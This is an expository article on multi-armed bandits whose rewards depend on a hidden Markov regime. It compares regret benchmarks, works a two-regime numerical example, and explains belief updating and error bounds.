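# Regret in bandit problems where a hidden Markov state changes the rewards

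## The problem: choosing arms while a hidden regime changes their rewards

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner picks one of several options in each of T rounds and receives a random reward from it, without finding out what rewards the other options would have given. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", and the options are called "arms". *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) retells the story of a gambler at a machine with several levers whose odds are unknown, who has to spend money on bad levers to find the good ones. Thompson studied the two-armed case in 1933 with clinical trials in mind. Later applications include banner advertising, pricing and recommendation systems.

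The textbook bandit problem assumes that an arm's reward odds never change. In a regime-switching bandit, an unobserved process moves among a few regimes, such as a rising and a falling market, and the current regime sets the reward odds of every arm. The learner sees only the rewards of the arms it chooses, and from these it has to work out each arm's reward odds in each regime, how the regimes follow one another, and which regime probably holds now.

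### The ordinary bandit

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard form of the problem, in which there are K arms and arm i has an unknown mean reward μ(i) between 0 and 1 that stays the same in every round. The highest of these means is μ*, and the gap of arm i is μ* − μ(i). The learner's regret after T rounds is T·μ* minus the sum of the means of the arms it pulled. Equivalently, regret is the sum over arms of the gap times the number of pulls. The best arm has a gap of zero, so pulling it adds no regret. The learner therefore tries to pull the other arms rarely, without knowing in advance which ones they are.

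Always pulling the arm with the best average so far does not work. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give a two-arm counterexample. The first arm always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, so it is better on average. A greedy learner tries each once. With probability 1/4, the second arm gives 0, its average falls below 1/2, and the learner never pulls it again, for an expected loss of 1/4 per round. That case alone adds about T/16 to the expected regret over T rounds, or 62,500 in a million rounds. The learner can also drop the better arm if early failures follow a first success. This happens because the learner sees only the chosen arm's reward. If it saw both rewards each round, greedy choice would soon correct the mistake. The learner therefore has to use some rounds for exploration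 (pulling arms to learn about them) instead of exploitation (pulling the arm that looks best).

The crudest remedy is to explore at random in a fixed share ε of the rounds, which adds at most εT to the regret. In the remaining rounds, estimation error adds regret of order √(T/ε), since a smaller ε leaves fewer samples of each arm. Setting ε near T^(−1/3) balances the two terms, and the total regret then grows as T^(2/3). Random exploration is wasteful because it samples every arm equally often, including arms that the data have already ruled out.

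Upper confidence bounds (UCB) avoid that waste. For each arm, the learner adds a bonus of √(2L/N) to the average reward so far, where N is the number of times it has pulled that arm, L = log(T²/δ), and δ is a small failure probability chosen beforehand. It then pulls the arm with the largest total. With a million rounds and δ = 0.01, L is about 32, so the bonus is 0.8 after a hundred pulls and 0.08 after ten thousand. The bonus is just large enough that the total lies above the arm's true mean with high probability. The learner therefore stops pulling an inferior arm once the arm's bonus falls below half its gap, which takes about 8L/gap² pulls, or some 4,100 of the million for a gap of 0.25. Each of those pulls adds the gap to the regret, so the arm contributes roughly 8L/gap, and for fixed gaps the total regret grows only as log T. Very small gaps make 8L/gap large, but each wrong pull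 then adds little regret. Chen and colleagues balance the two effects and obtain a worst-case bound of 8√(KTL), which no algorithm can improve on by more than logarithmic factors.

Thompson sampling replaces the bonus with a random draw. When arms pay 0 or 1, the learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's success rate, which starts flat and narrows as the arm is pulled. Each round, the learner draws one success rate per arm from these distributions and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Russo and colleagues illustrate this with three arms. The first succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in 2 of 5. Thompson sampling pulls the first arm with probability 0.82, the second almost never, and the third with probability 0.18. These are also the probabilities that each arm is the best, given these results. Random exploration would try the second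 and third arms equally often.

Both rules pool all of an arm's past rewards into one estimate, which makes sense only if the arm's reward distribution stays the same.

### What the growth rates mean

Theorists compare algorithms by how regret grows with the horizon T. A bound of O(√T) means that, for large T, regret stays below some constant times √T. A tilde over the O means the bound also omits logarithmic factors. The table uses natural logarithms and sets the constant to 1 in every row except the last.

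| Growth of regret | Regret at T = 1,000,000 | Average loss per round | Effect of doubling T |
|---|---|---|---|
| log T | 13.8 | 0.000014 | adds 0.7 |
| √T | 1,000 | 0.001 | multiplies by 1.41 |
| T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 0.01 | multiplies by 1.59 |
| linear, c·T | 1,000,000 × c | c | multiplies by 2 |

Every rate except the one in the last row is sublinear, so the learner's average loss per round shrinks towards zero, and in the long run it does as well as whatever the regret compares it with. Under the linear rate in the last row, the learner keeps losing c per round however long it plays.

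At realistic horizons, constants can matter more than exponents. For two arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, the worst-case UCB bound above is about 64,000, compared with 1,000 in the table. A √T guarantee with a large constant can therefore be weaker at T = 1,000,000 than a T^(2/3) guarantee with a small one. These are upper bounds, so a given run may have much lower regret.

### Adding a hidden chain

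*Regime Switching Bandits* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) gives the model its standard form. In each round t, the world is in one of a finite number of regimes, M_t. The learner cannot see the regime and chooses an arm. If the regime is m and the arm is i, the reward is 1 with probability μ(m, i) and 0 otherwise. The regime then changes from m to n with probability P(m, n), and these probabilities form the transition matrix P. The learner knows how many arms and regimes there are, but does not initially know P or the mean rewards μ(m, i).

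A process of this kind, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state, is a Markov chain. A chain that can get from any state to any other spends a fixed long-run share of its time in each state, and these shares form its stationary distribution. If a two-regime chain leaves regime 1 with probability p and regime 2 with probability q, it spends a share q/(p + q) of its time in regime 1. Regimes can be short-lived. In the two-regime case on which Zhou and colleagues tested their algorithm, the chain leaves regime 1 with probability 2/3 and regime 2 with probability 3/4, so in every round the regime is more likely to change than to stay the same.

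A shop owner chooses each day between a high and a low price. Demand is strong in some stretches and weak in others, because of a rival's promotion or a change in customers' mood that nobody at the shop has noticed. The owner sees only whether the day's customer bought at the posted price. A sale at the high price suggests strong demand but doesn't prove it. A trader choosing among strategies without knowing whether the market is bull or bear faces much the same problem. Zhou and colleagues point out that two or three regimes are enough in several such applications.

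Without the choice of arm, the problem is a hidden Markov model, which consists of an unobserved Markov chain and a series of noisy signals whose distribution depends on the chain's current state. Statisticians have long used such models to infer hidden states from recorded data. Adding the choice back gives a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the decision-maker observes the state only through noisy signals. In a general POMDP, an action can earn a reward, produce information about the state, and change the state. In the regime-switching bandit, an action can do only the first two. For example, one small trader's choice of strategy doesn't affect the market's regime. A bad pull therefore loses the learner that round's reward and possibly some information, but it never makes the hidden state worse.

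This restriction helps a good deal, but the problem is still not easy because a sensible choice depends on the whole history of arms and rewards. Every past reward gives some information about the present regime, though older rewards give less. A learner can condense this history into a belief, which is the probability of each regime given the history.

### A running example

The smallest interesting case has two regimes and two arms. In each round the chain stays in its current regime with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. The arms mirror each other:

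| | Arm A pays 1 with probability | Arm B pays 1 with probability |
|---|---|---|
| Regime 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Regime 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A regime lasts ten rounds on average, so a million rounds contain about 100,000 switches. The stationary distribution gives each regime probability 0.5, so the average reward from pulling either arm in every round converges to 0.5·0.8 + 0.5·0.2 = 0.5. Under the ordinary bandit definition, both gaps are therefore zero and there is no better arm to learn.

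The order of the rewards carries information about the regime. Over the long run arm A pays in half its pulls, but it pays with probability 0.644 if pulled in the round after a payout from A, and with probability 0.356 if pulled in the round after a failure. This information quickly becomes outdated. Even if a learner knew the current regime for certain, the probability of finding the same regime k rounds later would be 0.5 + 0.5·0.8^k, which is 0.9 after one round, 0.66 after five and 0.55 after ten, only slightly better than guessing.

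### Neighbouring models

Several other bandit models have hidden or moving states, and guarantees proved for one of them do not carry over to the next.

In a latent bandit the state is hidden but never changes. Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Bandits Revisited*, use the example of a recommender system that meets a new user of unknown type. The system already knows roughly what each type likes from past data, and only has to find out which type the user is. When the reward model is exact, their UCB-style algorithm has regret of order √(S·T·log T), where S is the number of states. This bound does not depend on the number of arms, which helps when a catalogue holds thousands of items and users fall into a handful of types. Because the state is fixed, evidence about it accumulates, and a learner that has identified it can stop looking. The learner in our running example has to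 keep looking because the state can change. *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits* (2020), by the same group, is much closer to the regime-switching model, since the user's state follows a Markov chain that the recommendations do not influence. Unlike in the regime-switching model, though, the learner has at least partial knowledge of the rewards in each state before the first round.

Restless bandits have many chains instead of one. In *Thompson Sampling in Non-Episodic Restless Bandits* (Jung, Abeille and Tewari, 2019), each arm has its own state, which follows one transition matrix when the learner pulls the arm and another when it does not. The learner sees the state of any arm it pulls. Because the chains are independent, pulling one arm reveals nothing about the others. When the arms share a regime, pulling one does give information about the others. In the running example, a payout from A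 suggests that B is less likely to pay. Some models have separate chains whose states are hidden, including the one in *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026).

In other models, the learner's actions affect the hidden state. *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (2025) studies a bandit in which each action affects the current reward and, through an unobserved state with linear dynamics, future rewards. The learner may therefore benefit from accepting a low reward now to steer the state toward higher rewards later. In a regime-switching bandit, actions don't affect the regime, so the only reason to accept a low reward is to gain information.

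Finally, some methods work without modeling how rewards change. One line of work lets the best arm vary over time but limits the number or total size of the changes, and Zhou and colleagues note that these methods need the limit to grow more slowly than T. A Markov chain violates this condition because its number of switches is proportional to T. Another line allows any sequence of rewards that does not react to the learner. Foster and Rakhlin present the Exp3 algorithm for this setting, which gives more weight to arms that have given high rewards and corrects for how seldom it tried the others. Its expected regret is of order √(K·T·log K), including in the running example. But this guarantee measures regret against the best single arm, and in the running example playing either arm throughout earns about 0.5 a round, while a player who could see the regime would earn 0.8.

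## What the learner is compared with

Exp3 has sublinear regret against the best single arm, but in the running example its regret against a player who sees the regime is proportional to T. Papers on hidden-state bandits compare the learner with at least five different players, called benchmarks, and two regret bounds with the same growth rate may use different benchmarks.

### Five benchmarks

In the formulas below, w(m) is the long-run share of rounds that the chain spends in regime m, I_t is the arm the learner pulls in round t, and R_t is the reward it gets.

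The state-aware benchmark is a player who sees the current regime and pulls the best arm for it. This player earns an average of Σ_m w(m)·max_i μ(m, i) per round. *Adaptive Exploration for Latent-State Bandits* (Jin, Hung and colleagues, 2026) uses this benchmark to define dynamic regret, the sum over rounds t of [max_i μ(M_t, i) − μ(M_t, I_t)].

The belief benchmark is a player who knows the transition matrix and all the mean rewards but, like the learner, sees only the rewards of the arms it pulls. If its belief is b, arm i has expected reward r(b, i) = Σ_m b(m)·μ(m, i). The highest long-run average reward that any such player can reach is ρ*, which satisfies the Bellman equation

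ρ* + v(b) = max_i [ r(b, i) + E( v(b′) | b, i ) ],

where b′ is the belief in the next round and v(b) measures how much a player gains in total, over the whole future, by starting from belief b instead of some other belief. Zhou and colleagues define regret as T·ρ* − Σ_t R_t. If every regime can follow every other with positive probability, ρ* is the same for all starting beliefs. One could also subtract the learner's reward from the most that an informed player can expect in exactly T rounds. That would change the regret by at most the bias span, the difference between the largest and smallest values of v, which does not grow with T.

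A myopic belief player has the same knowledge but leaves out the v term, so in every round it pulls the arm with the largest r(b, i). It never gives up immediate reward to learn about the regime, so it may collect less reward later.

The memoryless benchmark is the highest long-run average reward available to a player who uses only the latest observation, which in a bandit is the last reward. Azizzadenesheli, Lazaric and Anandkumar (2016) define it exactly in *Reinforcement Learning of POMDPs using Spectral Methods*. A policy π assigns a probability to each action after each observation. Its long-run average reward is η(π) = Σ_x ω_π(x)·r_π(x), where ω_π(x) is the share of time the system spends in state x under π and r_π(x) is the expected reward there. The benchmark is the largest η(π) among policies that give every action a probability above some minimum π_min after every observation.

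The last benchmark is the fixed-arm benchmark, max_i Σ_m w(m)·μ(m, i), which is the highest long-run average reward from always playing the same arm. Here w(m) is the long-run share of time the chain spends in state m, and μ(m, i) is the mean reward of arm i in that state. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Correlated Markovian Environments with Smoothed Reward Feedback* (Fiez, Sekar and Ratliff, 2018) uses a version of this benchmark for a model in which the arms influence the chain, so each arm has its own long-run shares w.

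The state-aware player earns the most, followed by the belief player. The myopic player earns at least as much as the best fixed arm, because it pulls that arm in every round unless another looks better. The memoryless player also earns at least as much as the best fixed arm if π_min is zero. If π_min is positive, it can earn less, for instance when one arm is best in every regime and the player still has to pull the others. Neither the myopic nor the memoryless player always earns more than the other, since a myopic player may never pull an informative arm that a memoryless one benefits from pulling.

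Some of the benchmarks can coincide, as they do in the two-regime case that Zhou and colleagues simulated. The first arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 in regime 1 and 0.5 in regime 2, and the second does so with probability 0.1 and 0.6. The first arm is better whenever regime 1 has probability above 1/9. The chain switches often enough that this probability is never below 1/3, even for a player told the previous regime. The belief player therefore pulls the first arm in every round, except the first round if its initial probability for regime 1 is below 1/9. Its benchmark equals the fixed-arm benchmark, about 0.712 per round, while the state-aware player averages 0.759. A learner that settled on the first arm without inferring the regime would have no long-run loss against the belief benchmark.

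Sublinear regret against one benchmark implies sublinear regret against every weaker one. The converse is false whenever the stronger benchmark earns more reward per round, because the difference in total reward is then proportional to T.

### Why regret against the state-aware player is linear

Zhou and colleagues dismiss the state-aware benchmark because the learner cannot foresee a switch. It loses some reward at each switch, and the number of switches is proportional to T, so its regret against this benchmark grows linearly with T.

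To make this precise, give the learner more help than it would ever get. Suppose it knows all the parameters and, before each pull, someone tells it which regime held in the previous round. Suppose also that from some regime k the chain can move to regime m or to regime n, which have different best arms (m or n may be k itself). Let Δ be the smallest gap between the best and second-best arm in these two regimes. Whatever arm the learner pulls after a round in regime k, that arm is wrong in m or wrong in n. Its expected loss in that round is therefore at least

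Δ · min( P(k, m), P(k, n) ).

The chain is in regime k for a fraction w(k) of the rounds, so expected regret is at least about w(k)·Δ·min(P(k, m), P(k, n))·T. This lower bound also applies to a learner without the extra help.

In the running example, Δ is 0.6 and the smaller transition probability from either regime is 0.1, so the loss is at least 0.06 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, the regime switches about 1,000 times. A player told the previous round's regime would pull the wrong arm once after each switch, losing about 600 in total. The actual learner has to detect each switch from its rewards, which takes longer.

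The proof requires switches that are unpredictable and change which arm is best. If one arm is best in every regime, or the regimes alternate on a fixed schedule, the bound is zero and sublinear regret may be possible.

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) describes the same obstacle in terms of information. The entropy rate of the sequence of best arms is the average number of bits per round needed to describe the sequence given its past. The paper gives an upper bound on per-round regret in terms of this rate and, for one family of problems, a lower bound as well. To play the best arm every time, the decision-maker has to receive information faster than the entropy rate. In the running example the entropy rate is 0.47 bits per round, but a single reward carries at most 0.28 bits about the current regime, so no method of inference can identify the best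 arm every time.

### The running example in numbers

The players between the fixed arm's 0.5 and the state-aware player's 0.8 take more work.

Take a memoryless rule that pulls arm A with probability x after a payout and y after a failure. Solving for its long-run behaviour gives an average reward of

0.5 + 0.144·(x − y)(x + y − 1) / (1 − 0.288·(x − y)²).

All four deterministic rules earn exactly 0.5, since they have either x = y or x + y = 1. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues warn that deterministic memoryless policies may perform poorly, and here such policies do no better than always pulling the same arm. For example, the rule "A after a payout, B after a failure" sends the player to A, the wrong arm, when B pays out in regime 2. The best rule has x = 1 and y ≈ 0.46 and earns 0.539. Because it randomizes after failures, it pulls A in about three quarters of the rounds, so a payout probably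 came from A and is weak evidence for regime 1. Requiring a minimum probability of π_min = 0.1 lowers the benchmark to about 0.524.

A player who remembers its last arm and whether it won can stay with that arm after a win and switch after a loss. An arm is right if it is the better one in the current regime.

- If the last arm was right, it paid with probability 0.8. The player then stayed, and is right again if the regime held, which has probability 0.9. With probability 0.2 the arm failed and the player switched, and it is right only if the regime changed too, which has probability 0.1. The total is 0.8·0.9 + 0.2·0.1 = 0.74.
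- If the last arm was wrong, it paid with probability 0.2, and staying is right only if the regime changed. With probability 0.8 it failed, and switching is right if the regime held. The total is 0.2·0.1 + 0.8·0.9 = 0.74.

The player is thus right in 74% of rounds after the first, however it started, and earns 0.74·0.8 + 0.26·0.2 = 0.592 + 0.052 = 0.644 per round. This rule counts as memoryless only if the "latest observation" includes the arm. Zhou and colleagues describe the memoryless benchmark as using only the reward, so its value here is 0.539. Including the arm would raise it to at least 0.644.

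The belief player improves on this by using older rewards. In this example it is also the myopic player. A payout from A is exactly as strong a sign of regime 1 as a failure from B, so the choice of arm doesn't affect what the player learns, and the player loses nothing by taking the arm that looks better now.

Let c be the probability, just before a pull, that the chosen arm is right. If c is at most 0.8, one failure makes the other arm look at least as good, so the belief player does what the stay-or-switch player does and has an expected reward of 0.644 in the next round. If c is above 0.8, as it always is after two payouts in a row, the belief player keeps its arm even after a failure, and its expected reward in the next round is 0.644 + 0.48·(c − 0.8). Because the regime may have just changed, c never exceeds 0.872, however long the run of payouts, so the belief player's advantage over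 the stay-or-switch player is at most 0.035 in any round. The advantage, averaged numerically over the long-run distribution of c, is about 0.015, which puts ρ* at about 0.659.

| Player | Average reward per round | Reward over 10,000 rounds | Loss against the belief benchmark | Loss against the state-aware benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | 0.500 | 5,000 | 1,590 | 3,000 |
| Memoryless (last reward only) | 0.539 | 5,390 | 1,200 | 2,610 |
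| Stay after a win, switch after a loss | 0.644 | 6,440 | 150 | 1,560 |
| Belief (also myopic) | 0.659 | 6,590 | 0 | 1,410 |
| State-aware | 0.800 | 8,000 | none (earns 1,410 more) | 0 |

A player who sees only rewards can close more than half of the gap between a fixed arm and the state-aware player, and can achieve most of that improvement using the last pull alone. The remaining gap of 1,410 comes from not seeing the state, and no learning algorithm can avoid it.

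For any summary Z of the history, Jin and colleagues divide dynamic regret into two parts. The first is how much the best rule that uses only Z loses compared with the state-aware player, and the second is how much the learner loses compared with that rule. If Z is the last arm and its reward, the first part is between 1,410 and 1,560 over 10,000 rounds of the running example. Learning can shrink only the second part, unless the learner switches to a richer summary.

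### A fast rate against a weak benchmark

In the running example, the best fixed arm has an expected reward of 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, so a learner with regret of at most √T against it is guaranteed at least 5,000 − 100 = 4,900 in expectation. The belief benchmark has an expected reward of 6,590, so a learner with regret of at most T^(2/3) against it is guaranteed at least 6,590 − 464, or about 6,130. The second guarantee is about 25% higher, even though its regret bound grows faster with T.

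A regret bound of C·T^(2/3) against the belief benchmark guarantees more reward than a bound of √T against a fixed arm once C·T^(2/3) − √T is less than 0.159·T. This holds for C up to about 3.6 at 10,000 rounds and up to about 16 at a million. With C = 100, it holds only after around 250 million rounds. If the stronger benchmark earns strictly more per round, the bound against it eventually gives the better guarantee, but this may take longer than any horizon that matters. A learner with a guarantee against a fixed arm may also earn far more than the guaranteed amount.

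Zhou and colleagues list their T^(2/3) bound beside earlier √T bounds, which measure regret against the best fixed arm or the best memoryless policy. They note that both benchmarks generally fall short of the belief benchmark by an amount linear in T. In their own simulated case, however, the best fixed arm does not fall short by a linear amount.

### The case for each benchmark

Fiez and colleagues defend comparing the learner with the best fixed arm. They grant that the best policy may change arms with the state, but argue that a learner who never observes the state and has no prior over it cannot find such a policy. They add that this comparison is standard for Markovian bandits and is often called "weak regret". Their argument is sound against the state-aware benchmark. It is less convincing against the belief benchmark, which does not require observing the state either and relies on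 parameters that a learner can sometimes estimate. In their model, though, the learner commits to an arm for increasingly long blocks and receives one averaged reward per block. Tracking a fast-changing state from such data is nearly impossible, so a fixed arm is a natural comparison.

There are also problems in which playing one arm throughout is optimal in the long run. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* identifies a class of them, "self-degrading" bandits, which includes all bandits whose unplayed arms do not change state and some models of communication channels. For this class, the weak benchmark matches the best general policy in the long run. A learner can also achieve much lower regret against it, close to log T, whereas competing with the best general policy can force regret of order √T even if the learner sees the state of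 the arm it plays. The running example is far from this class.

Another reason to compare the learner with a weaker policy is that the optimal one can be hard to compute. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026), a review, notes that the optimum with known parameters is typically unavailable in restless bandits, so researchers use a particular policy instead and again speak of weak regret. For general POMDPs, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues cite results that finding the optimal policy is PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon (at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory) and uncomputable over an infinite one. Memoryless policies are easier to handle, but finding the best stochastic one is still NP-hard. Most regret proofs avoid the problem by assuming an oracle that returns the optimal policy for any given model. Zhou and colleagues do so for belief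 policies, and Azizzadenesheli and colleagues for memoryless ones.

These hardness results concern worst cases with many states, in models where actions may change the state. If there are only two regimes and both remain possible after every round, the belief is a single number, and a computer can solve the Bellman equation approximately on a fine grid. The myopic player's choices take little computation for any moderate number of regimes, because each round requires only one belief update and one comparison of arms.

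The belief benchmark is usually the most informative of the five for someone who has to act on the learner's choices. The shop owner choosing between two prices wants to know how much more revenue better learning could bring in. Regret against a fixed price leaves out the extra revenue from changing the price with demand, and regret against a state-aware player includes revenue that no pricing rule could have earned from sales data. The state-aware benchmark becomes useful if the owner can pay to learn the state of demand, because the difference between it and the belief benchmark is the most that this information could be worth per round.

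### Does the benchmark depend on the learner?

Li and Stoltz (2026), in *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics*, object to benchmarks that use beliefs built from rewards. In their model, the learner sees a context before each choice, such as economic indicators whose distribution depends on the hidden state. The benchmarks they consider sum, over the rounds, the highest expected reward of any arm given certain information. If this information includes the learner's past rewards, it varies with the arms the learner pulled. Li and Stoltz attribute the use of past rewards to Zhou and colleagues and call it somewhat unnatural, because "the benchmark is not intrinsic and depends on the strategy used". They prefer beliefs based on contexts alone, which are the same for every learner.

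A benchmark of that form does have this problem. If the running example had a third arm, C, that paid with probability 0.5 in both regimes, a learner that always pulled C would learn nothing about the regime, and its belief would stay at one half for each. Under that belief, all three arms would have an expected reward of 0.5. The learner would therefore have zero regret in every round against the best arm under its own belief, because that benchmark uses only what the learner has observed.

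T·ρ* does not have this defect. The transition matrix and the mean rewards determine ρ*, and the player who attains it builds its belief from its own pulls. Adding arm C leaves ρ* at 0.659, since either A or B always looks at least as good, so the learner that only pulls C has regret of 0.159 per round, or 1,590 over 10,000 rounds. Zhou and colleagues define regret this way. Their proof uses the learner's own belief only to express what the learner earns, and ρ* stays fixed. The objection therefore applies to a round-by-round benchmark computed along the learner's history, not to their theorem. It also does not apply to a benchmark set by a myopic player that follows its own history.

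Li and Stoltz's remedy also requires contexts. A regime-switching bandit has none, so a belief based on contexts alone would stay at the long-run shares w(m), and the benchmark would reduce to the best fixed arm. Even when there are contexts, a benchmark that ignores rewards can be too weak, because a learner may get more information about the state from its rewards and earn more than the benchmark.

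Li and Stoltz discuss a subtler difficulty with their definition. They credit the learner with the expected reward of its chosen arm under the context-only belief, and the resulting regret is known as pseudo-regret. But the learner chose that arm partly because of past rewards, which carry information about the state that this belief lacks, so the credited amount can differ from the learner's actual expected reward. For their algorithm, which updates its reward estimates only at long intervals, they prove that the credited total and the actual total differ by at most order T^(5/8), up to logarithmic factors.

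### Frequentist and Bayesian regret

Two regret bounds that use the same benchmark can still average over different quantities. Let θ be the unknown parameters, which are the transition matrix and the mean rewards, and let R_T(θ) be the expected regret when the true parameters are θ. A frequentist bound limits R_T(θ) for every θ that satisfies the theorem's assumptions, though its constant may depend on θ. A Bayesian bound limits only the average of R_T(θ) over a prior distribution on θ, usually the prior that the algorithm uses.

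A frequentist bound that is uniform over a set of parameters implies the same Bayesian bound for every prior on that set. The converse fails because an average regret of 500 over 10,000 rounds could come from regret of 5,000 on parameters with a tenth of the prior probability and none on the rest. If the shop owner's market is in that tenth, the regret is ten times the average. A badly chosen prior may put almost no weight near the true parameters, and the average then barely reflects the regret there.

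Bayesian analysis suits Thompson sampling because, given the same data, the true parameters and the ones the learner draws have the same distribution, which makes the proof much simpler. Several regret results for hidden-state problems are Bayesian, including the one by Jung and colleagues for Thompson sampling in restless bandits.

*Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (Russo, Metelli and Restelli, 2025) describes two earlier analyses of POMDPs with known observation probabilities, one frequentist and one Bayesian, that used different benchmarks. The frequentist analysis reached regret of order √T, but only against belief-based policies that give every action some minimum probability. The Bayesian analysis measured regret against the unrestricted optimum, but assumed that its parameter estimates converge to the truth. In the running example, forcing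 the belief player to give each arm a probability of at least 0.05 lowers its average reward from 0.659 to about 0.643. A learner that matched this restricted player perfectly would still earn about 160 less reward than the unrestricted one over 10,000 rounds, and the gap would grow in proportion to T.

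## Tracking the regime: how beliefs are updated and how errors in them stay bounded

In the running example, a player who knows all the parameters earns about 0.659 per round by updating the probability of each regime every round, which takes one short calculation. A learner does the same calculation with estimated parameters, so every update is slightly off, and each one starts from the previous result.

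### The update

Let b(m) be the probability of regime m just before a pull, given all earlier arms and rewards. After pulling arm i and seeing the reward, the player updates these probabilities in two steps.

The first step, correction, uses Bayes' rule to take account of the reward. Let g(m) be the probability of the observed reward in regime m, which is μ(m, i) after a payout and 1 − μ(m, i) after a failure. The corrected probabilities are

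x(m) = b(m)·g(m) / Σ_k b(k)·g(k).

They describe the regime in the round just played. The second step, prediction, allows for a change of regime before the next pull:

b′(n) = Σ_m x(m)·P(m, n).

The order of the steps depends on whether the signal comes before or after the state moves. In the general POMDP in *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the signal comes after, so prediction is the first step.

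In the running example, a payout from arm A multiplies the odds of regime 1 by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a failure divides them by 4. Prediction turns a probability x into 0.1 + 0.8x, moving it a fifth of the way back to 0.5. If a player starts at 0.5 and pulls A four times, getting two payouts and then two failures, the probability of regime 1 changes as follows.

| Reward from A | Before the pull | After correction | After prediction |
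|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.740 |
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.919 | 0.835 |
| 0 | 0.835 | 0.559 | 0.547 |
| 0 | 0.547 | 0.232 | 0.286 |

After the first failure, A still has the higher expected reward, 0.528 against 0.472 for B. After the second, B's is higher, 0.629 against 0.371, and the player switches to B. The belief has now fallen to 0.286. If the regime could never change, the two payouts and two failures would cancel and the belief would return to 0.5. It falls further here because the prediction steps weaken the evidence from the payouts before the failures arrive.

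When each arm has its own hidden chain, as in *Online Restless Bandits with Unobserved States* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2023), the learner keeps a separate belief for each arm and corrects only the belief about the arm it pulled. It updates the other beliefs using the prediction step alone, so they drift towards their long-run values.

### Why errors fade

The next table repeats the four pulls for two players who make mistakes. The first has the right parameters but starts with a belief of 0.95 instead of 0.5. The second starts at 0.5 but thinks the regime switches with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1.

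| Reward from A | Correct belief | Wrong starting belief | Wrong switching probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.500 | 0.950 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.890 | 0.770 |
| 1 | 0.835 | 0.876 | 0.887 |
| 0 | 0.547 | 0.611 | 0.647 |
| 0 | 0.286 | 0.325 | 0.333 |

The first player's error falls from 0.45 to 0.04 in four rounds. The second player makes the same mistake in every prediction step, but their error peaks at 0.10 after the third reward and falls to 0.05 after the fourth.

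The reason is clear from the log-odds, log(b/(1 − b)). Suppose two players have the right parameters and see the same arms and rewards, but start with different beliefs. Correction adds the same amount, either log 4 or −log 4, to both players' log-odds, so the difference between them doesn't change. Prediction pulls both beliefs towards 0.5 and shrinks the difference in log-odds by at least a fifth, whatever the beliefs are. After 20 rounds, at most 1.2% of the original difference remains. This is called the forgetting property of hidden Markov filters, where a filter is any procedure that updates the probabilities of a hidden state as signals arrive.

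Forgetting also limits the error that wrong parameters cause. Suppose they add an error of at most d to the log-odds in each round. An error from the previous round has shrunk to at most 0.8d, one from the round before that to at most 0.64d, and so on. The total error is at most d·(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5d, however many rounds have passed.

The general argument works for any number of regimes if the smallest entry of the transition matrix, ε, is positive. Every regime can then follow every other with a probability between ε and 1 − ε. Knowing the previous regime therefore changes the probability of any particular next regime by a factor of at most (1 − ε)/ε, and each round removes at least a share ε/(1 − ε) of the influence of the past. What remains after one round is at most

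α = 1 − ε/(1 − ε) = (1 − 2ε)/(1 − ε).

In the running example, ε is 0.1 and the general argument gives α = 0.889. A direct calculation gives 0.8, which means faster forgetting than the general argument guarantees.

### The belief-error bound

De Castro, Gassiat and Le Corff (2015), in *Consistent estimation of the filtering and marginal smoothing distributions in nonparametric hidden Markov models*, turned this argument into an explicit bound for models without actions. They write the filter's error as a sum of one-round errors, carry each forward to the present through the true filter, and add up the results. Zhou and colleagues adapt the bound to a player who chooses arms. If b̂ is the belief computed with estimates μ̂ and P̂, then in every round

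Σ_m |b̂(m) − b(m)| ≤ L1·‖μ̂ − μ‖ + L2·‖P̂ − P‖,

where

L1 = 4M·((1 − ε)/ε)² / min(μ_min, 1 − μ_max),

L2 = 4M·(1 − ε)²/ε³ + √M.

M is the number of regimes, and μ_min and μ_max are the smallest and largest mean rewards. The reward error ‖μ̂ − μ‖ is the largest total error of any arm, summed over the regimes. The transition error ‖P̂ − P‖ is the square root of the sum of squared errors in the entries of P̂. Both beliefs start from the same value. De Castro and colleagues also allow for a wrong starting belief, whose effect shrinks by the factor α each round.

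In the proof by De Castro and colleagues, the main part of L2 is (1 − ε)²/ε³, the product of three factors. The first is 1/ε. A wrong transition matrix can disturb the belief in one round by an amount proportional to ‖P̂ − P‖/ε, because the correction step divides by a probability that may be small. The second is (1 − ε)/ε, the most that later rewards can magnify this disturbance. The third comes from summing the shrinking contributions of all past rounds, which gives 1/(1 − α), also equal to (1 − ε)/ε.

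For reward errors, the smallest probability of any reward replaces the first ε, so the bound also breaks down when payouts or failures are extremely rare. Suppose an arm pays with probability 0.02 in one regime and 0.01 in the other. A payout then doubles the odds of the first regime. A learner that overestimates the second probability by 0.01 would put both at 0.02, so the same payout would not change its odds.

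*Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Known Observation Model in Average-Reward Setting* (2024) gives a version of the belief-error bound for learners that already know how likely each signal is in each state. Such a learner makes no reward error, so only the error in its estimated transition probabilities matters.

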